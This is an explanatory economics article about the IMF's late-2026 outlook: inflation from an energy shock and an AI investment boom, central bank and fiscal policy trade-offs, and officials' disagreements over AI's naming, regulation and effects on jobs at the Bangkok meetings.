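IMF staff expect world consumer prices to rise by 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. These forecasts are 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points higher than in April, according to Xinhua. The staff expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to fall more slowly, from 3.9% in 2026 to 3.7% in 2027. They expect it to return to 2% at the end of 2027 in Japan and Britain, and in mid-2028 in the United States and the euro area.

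The IMF outlook breaks inflation down by cause in a chart called "Decomposition of Inflation Drivers". The two forecasts for 2026 also allow a rough split. If food and energy make up 30% of what people buy, they account for about 2 points of the 4.7%, and everything else accounts for 2.7 points. Those 2.7 points still include some of the energy shock, since airlines charge more when jet fuel is expensive. They also include price rises from AI demand, such as those for computers and construction work. World inflation was already 4.1% in 2025, so part of it has older causes.

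AI could add more to inflation if suppliers fall behind. Yicai's *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (2026), an interview with Deniz Igan, a division chief in the IMF's research department, describes an October scenario in which companies keep spending but Asian hardware makers cannot meet the demand. Prices of high-tech products jump and the productivity gains come later. US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028, the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points more, and world GDP is only 0.2% above the baseline by 2029. In the IMF's more hopeful scenario, inflation stays moderate because productivity keeps pace with demand.

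### The choice for central banks

A central bank fights inflation by raising interest rates. Loans become more expensive, so households and firms buy less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. If strong demand caused the inflation, this also brings output back to a level the economy can sustain. But higher rates don't increase the supply of oil, and if an oil shortage caused the inflation, they further reduce output that has already fallen.

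Leaving interest rates unchanged also has a drawback, because borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms when expected inflation rises. If a central bank's rate is 4% and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is 2%. If they come to expect 4% inflation, the real rate falls to zero, which encourages borrowing when the central bank wants less of it.

Igan told Yicai that the right response depends on whether supply has been lost. When prices rise because traders fear a disruption, the effect is more likely to be temporary, and central banks can wait. A real loss of supply usually has larger, longer-lasting effects and calls for tighter policy. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz clearly caused a real loss of supply. Even during a scare, Igan added, central banks should watch whether price rises spread from energy, fertilizer and food to other goods, whether wage growth speeds up, and whether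 people start to expect higher inflation.

She also said that economies with both an energy shock and an AI boom need tighter policy than those with the energy shock alone. A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows why:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here π is inflation and y is how far output is above the sustainable level, both in percent. If a chip exporter has 4% inflation and output 1% above the sustainable level, the rule gives an interest rate of 7.5%. For an oil importer with the same inflation, no part in the boom, and output 2% below the sustainable level, the rule gives 6%. Both rates look high because the rule assumes a normal real interest rate of 2%, but that assumption does not affect the 1.5-point gap between them.

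The euro area is closer to the second country. The European Central Bank had nevertheless begun raising rates by mid-October, as had the Federal Reserve, according to Yicai.

### Why debt makes the next shock harder

Governments can soften a shock by spending more or taxing less, but they have to borrow to do it. Georgieva told delegates in Bangkok that "a heavy load of public debt" was limiting governments' room to maneuver, Xinhua reported.

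The limit comes from the interest. A government keeps its debt steady as a share of GDP if its budget balance before interest payments equals

d × (r − g) / (1 + g)

where d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on it, and g is the growth of nominal GDP. Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP and nominal GDP grows by 4% a year. At an interest rate of 3%, the government can run a deficit of about 1% of GDP before interest without its debt ratio rising. At 5%, it needs a surplus of about 1%. The difference, 2% of GDP a year, is money it can no longer spend on fuel rebates or a bank rescue unless it lets the debt ratio rise. The change takes years, because the government pays the new rate only on new debt and on old debt it refinances. Much of the cost of 2026's higher rates will therefore come later.

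How much higher rates add to a country's debt burden also depends on their cause. Roubini (2026), in *全球经济何以如此有韧性*, expects bond yields to stay high mainly because of the AI boom, and less because of inflation, deficits or debt. If the boom raises a country's growth and its interest rate by the same amount, its debt is barely harder to carry. A country outside the boom faces the higher interest rate without the extra growth, so its debt becomes harder to carry.

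Some countries were in this position well before the Bangkok meetings. The IMF's *Global Economy Endures War Shock* describes rising government bond yields, weaker currencies and pressure from investors withdrawing money in emerging Asian economies. Petrol prices there had risen by 40% since the war began. The hardest-hit countries relied heavily on imported energy and had little room to respond.

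Banks can make the problem worse. In many developing economies, they hold a lot of their own government's bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The banks may then lend less, and if they need rescuing, the government has to borrow more when lenders trust it least. The IMF's October outlook has a chart on this link between governments and banks.

### What the IMF advised

Tenreyro urged central banks to keep policy tight, according to Eastmoney's *IMF首席经济学家Tenreyro敦促各国央行采取“紧缩性政策立场* (2026). Georgieva gave the same advice, but only for places where inflation persists. In August she had said she worried that tight policy would hold back growth, but that central banks still had to focus on price stability, according to CFi's *能源冲击没完？* (2026). The usual argument for acting early is that inflation becomes harder to stop once workers and firms build it into wages and contracts.

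Igan wanted central banks to explain how they read the data and how they would react to different outcomes, without announcing their next move. For example, a bank might say it will raise rates if wage growth passes a certain level. When asked whether talking so much about unknowns could create uncertainty, Igan agreed that this was the difficult part.

Georgieva asked finance ministers for decisive fiscal consolidation, which means reducing deficits by cutting spending or raising taxes. This would give governments room to borrow in the next crisis. It would also reduce demand, so central banks would not have to raise rates as far. In August she said every country needed a credible plan for its debt and deficits. Such a plan can help before any cuts take effect, because investors will lend at lower rates if they believe it.

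Help with energy bills costs less if it goes to the people who need it most. If a government spends $10 billion holding down fuel prices, and the poorest fifth of households buy 10% of the fuel, those households receive $1 billion of the benefit. Giving them $2 billion in cash instead would help them twice as much for a fifth of the cost, and they would still save money by using less fuel. A subsidy also keeps demand for scarce oil high, which raises the price for other countries.

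The IMF's October outlook examines how long governments' relief measures last and how well they are targeted. A separate chapter on past cost-of-living crises uses model simulations to compare kinds of help. World Bank economists also called for targeted relief in *The global economy has been resilient*. Targeting is difficult in practice because a government must know who is poor and have a way to pay them. If it lacks those records, a fuel subsidy may be the only help it can provide quickly.

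Igan said policymakers should keep high share prices and the concentration of the boom in a few technology companies from leading to a sharp correction. Supervisors can make banks hold enough capital to absorb losses, and they can limit how much investors borrow to buy shares. The Associated Press reported that AI shares fell across Asia on the day the IMF published its outlook, and that South Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower.

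Tenreyro also said the AI supply chain depends on a small number of countries and companies, according to Kommersant. She wanted governments to make supply more resilient instead of reacting to shocks. More supply is the only remedy for the central banks' problem that both lowers prices and raises output, as a new power line or a second source of chips would. But it takes years to build, and it costs money while governments are trying to cut their deficits.

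### What the members agreed on

The International Monetary and Financial Committee, a group of ministers and central bankers that steers the IMF, met on October 17. Its chair, Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, praised the world economy's "remarkable resilience" but said there was "no room for complacency", as Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski (2026) reported in *IMFC chair says global economy resilient*. Nearly half the delegates walked out while Russia's finance minister spoke, but Al-Jadaan said all members had agreed to the chair's statement.

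In their statement, IMF members credited "advanced intelligence technologies" with boosting investment and trade, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026). They also warned that the technologies' uncertain impact, together with rising bond yields in major economies, could worsen financial weaknesses. They judged that the risks to growth were mostly on the downside.

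The policymakers' most concrete promise concerned poor countries. They encouraged more support for governments that have sustainable debt and a strong reform program but are temporarily short of money. Several members assured the IMF of support for the fund it uses to lend to low-income countries. The debt condition matters because a loan can help a solvent government get through a year of expensive fuel, but only adds to the debt of a government that cannot repay what it already owes.

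### Where officials disagreed about AI

The phrase "advanced intelligence" came out of a dispute over names, and the final statement contained neither "artificial intelligence" nor "super intelligence". President Trump prefers "super intelligence", and American officials pressed the other members to use it in the statement. German finance minister Lars Klingbeil said he would keep calling the technology artificial intelligence. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Georgieva that Americans now pronounce AI "SI", according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

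US Treasury undersecretary Erin Browne also disagreed with the IMF on substance, saying it was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to positive shocks such as AI. Georgieva said AI was already strengthening the world economy but could harm it if large productivity gains came more slowly than people hoped. AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks* (2026) reported that, in a speech a week earlier, she had listed three threats to the economy: the AI investment boom, high energy prices and record public debt.

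Browne's criticism is only partly fair. The October outlook models a market correction that would lower world GDP by 1.1% by 2028, but it also models an AI success. The criticism applies better to the baseline, which includes little of what AI might add to productivity, though leaving out gains whose timing nobody can yet predict is not necessarily pessimistic.

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said AI could increase global imbalances because it requires large investments in hardware and software. Korea's soaring current account surplus is an extreme example. Other countries must run matching deficits, which they finance by borrowing abroad or selling assets, so a sudden loss of confidence can hurt them badly.

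Speakers also differed over how to regulate AI. Georgieva compared its development to Formula One cars racing without barriers to protect the crowd. She thought industry self-regulation was appropriate, with input from society and the main AI countries, because governments are poorly placed to oversee something that changes so fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said safety standards should not be completely voluntary and favored regulation by the countries that produce AI. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier that countries would agree on standards for testing AI.

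### Jobs

Georgieva called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless", the Associated Press reported. The IMF estimates that AI will over time improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide. That share would include a translator who handles twice as many pages with AI as well as one whose employer no longer needs her, so it is not a forecast that 40% of workers will lose their jobs.

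*IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Georgieva described three trends from an IMF study during a panel in Bangkok. AI might transform or create about 10% of jobs. Repetitive work will disappear. People who earn money from the boom will spend some of it on services, which creates jobs in places like cafés and restaurants. Georgieva judged the net effect positive but noted that service jobs often pay little. She gave the example of young people who would once have started in routine professional work and now serve coffee.

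Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI with freer trade, which made the world richer overall but took away the livelihoods of millions of factory workers. He said governments have to help the people who lose out or face a backlash. Retraining and income support also cost money, so they make it harder to achieve the smaller deficits Georgieva called for.

Developing countries were short of jobs before AI became a concern. World Bank president Ajay Banga said 1.2 billion young people will reach working age over the coming decade, while current projections show only 420 million new jobs, Xinhua reported.

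The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, speaking in Berlin a week before the meetings, saw two possible crises. Many workers could lose their jobs if AI raises productivity as hoped, and the heavy investment in data centers could end in a costly financial correction if it doesn't. Rodrik said nobody knows which is coming. Both could happen together if AI replaces many workers but earns its makers too little.

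### Will governments follow the advice?

Cutting deficits is unpopular, and Roubini warned that coming elections in the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Spain could bring more populist policies and larger fiscal risks. He was describing the general outlook, not replying to the IMF, but such policies could make it harder for governments to cut deficits as Georgieva asked.

He also gave a reason to think governments may act under pressure. In April 2025, the average US tariff rate rose to 21.5%, markets reacted violently, and Trump backed down. The rate has since fallen to 9.6%. If finance ministers respond the same way, they may cut deficits only after investors have driven up government borrowing costs, when the cuts are most painful.

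Too much tightening at once is also a risk. Roubini noted that further rate rises could weaken growth and threaten financial stability when public and private debts are high. Budget cuts also slow growth. If every government reduced its deficit by 0.5% of GDP in the same year, and each dollar of cuts lowered output by 60 cents, world growth would fall by 0.3 percentage points, about as much as AI investment plausibly adds. Countries with strong AI demand can cut first with less risk than most of the euro area, where growth is weaker.

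In November, Georgieva put more weight on the danger of a slowdown. On November 6, she said central banks fighting inflation should also take account of a possible AI-led slowdown, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*. A day later, she said worries about reliance on AI investment and high asset prices were affecting markets worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Market Volatility Complicates Central Banks’ Inflation Fight*.

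This does not contradict her October advice, but it makes that advice harder to carry out. Changes in interest rates often take a year or more to have their full effect. If a central bank raises rates in late 2026 to restrain AI demand, that demand may already have faded by the time the higher rates reduce spending.
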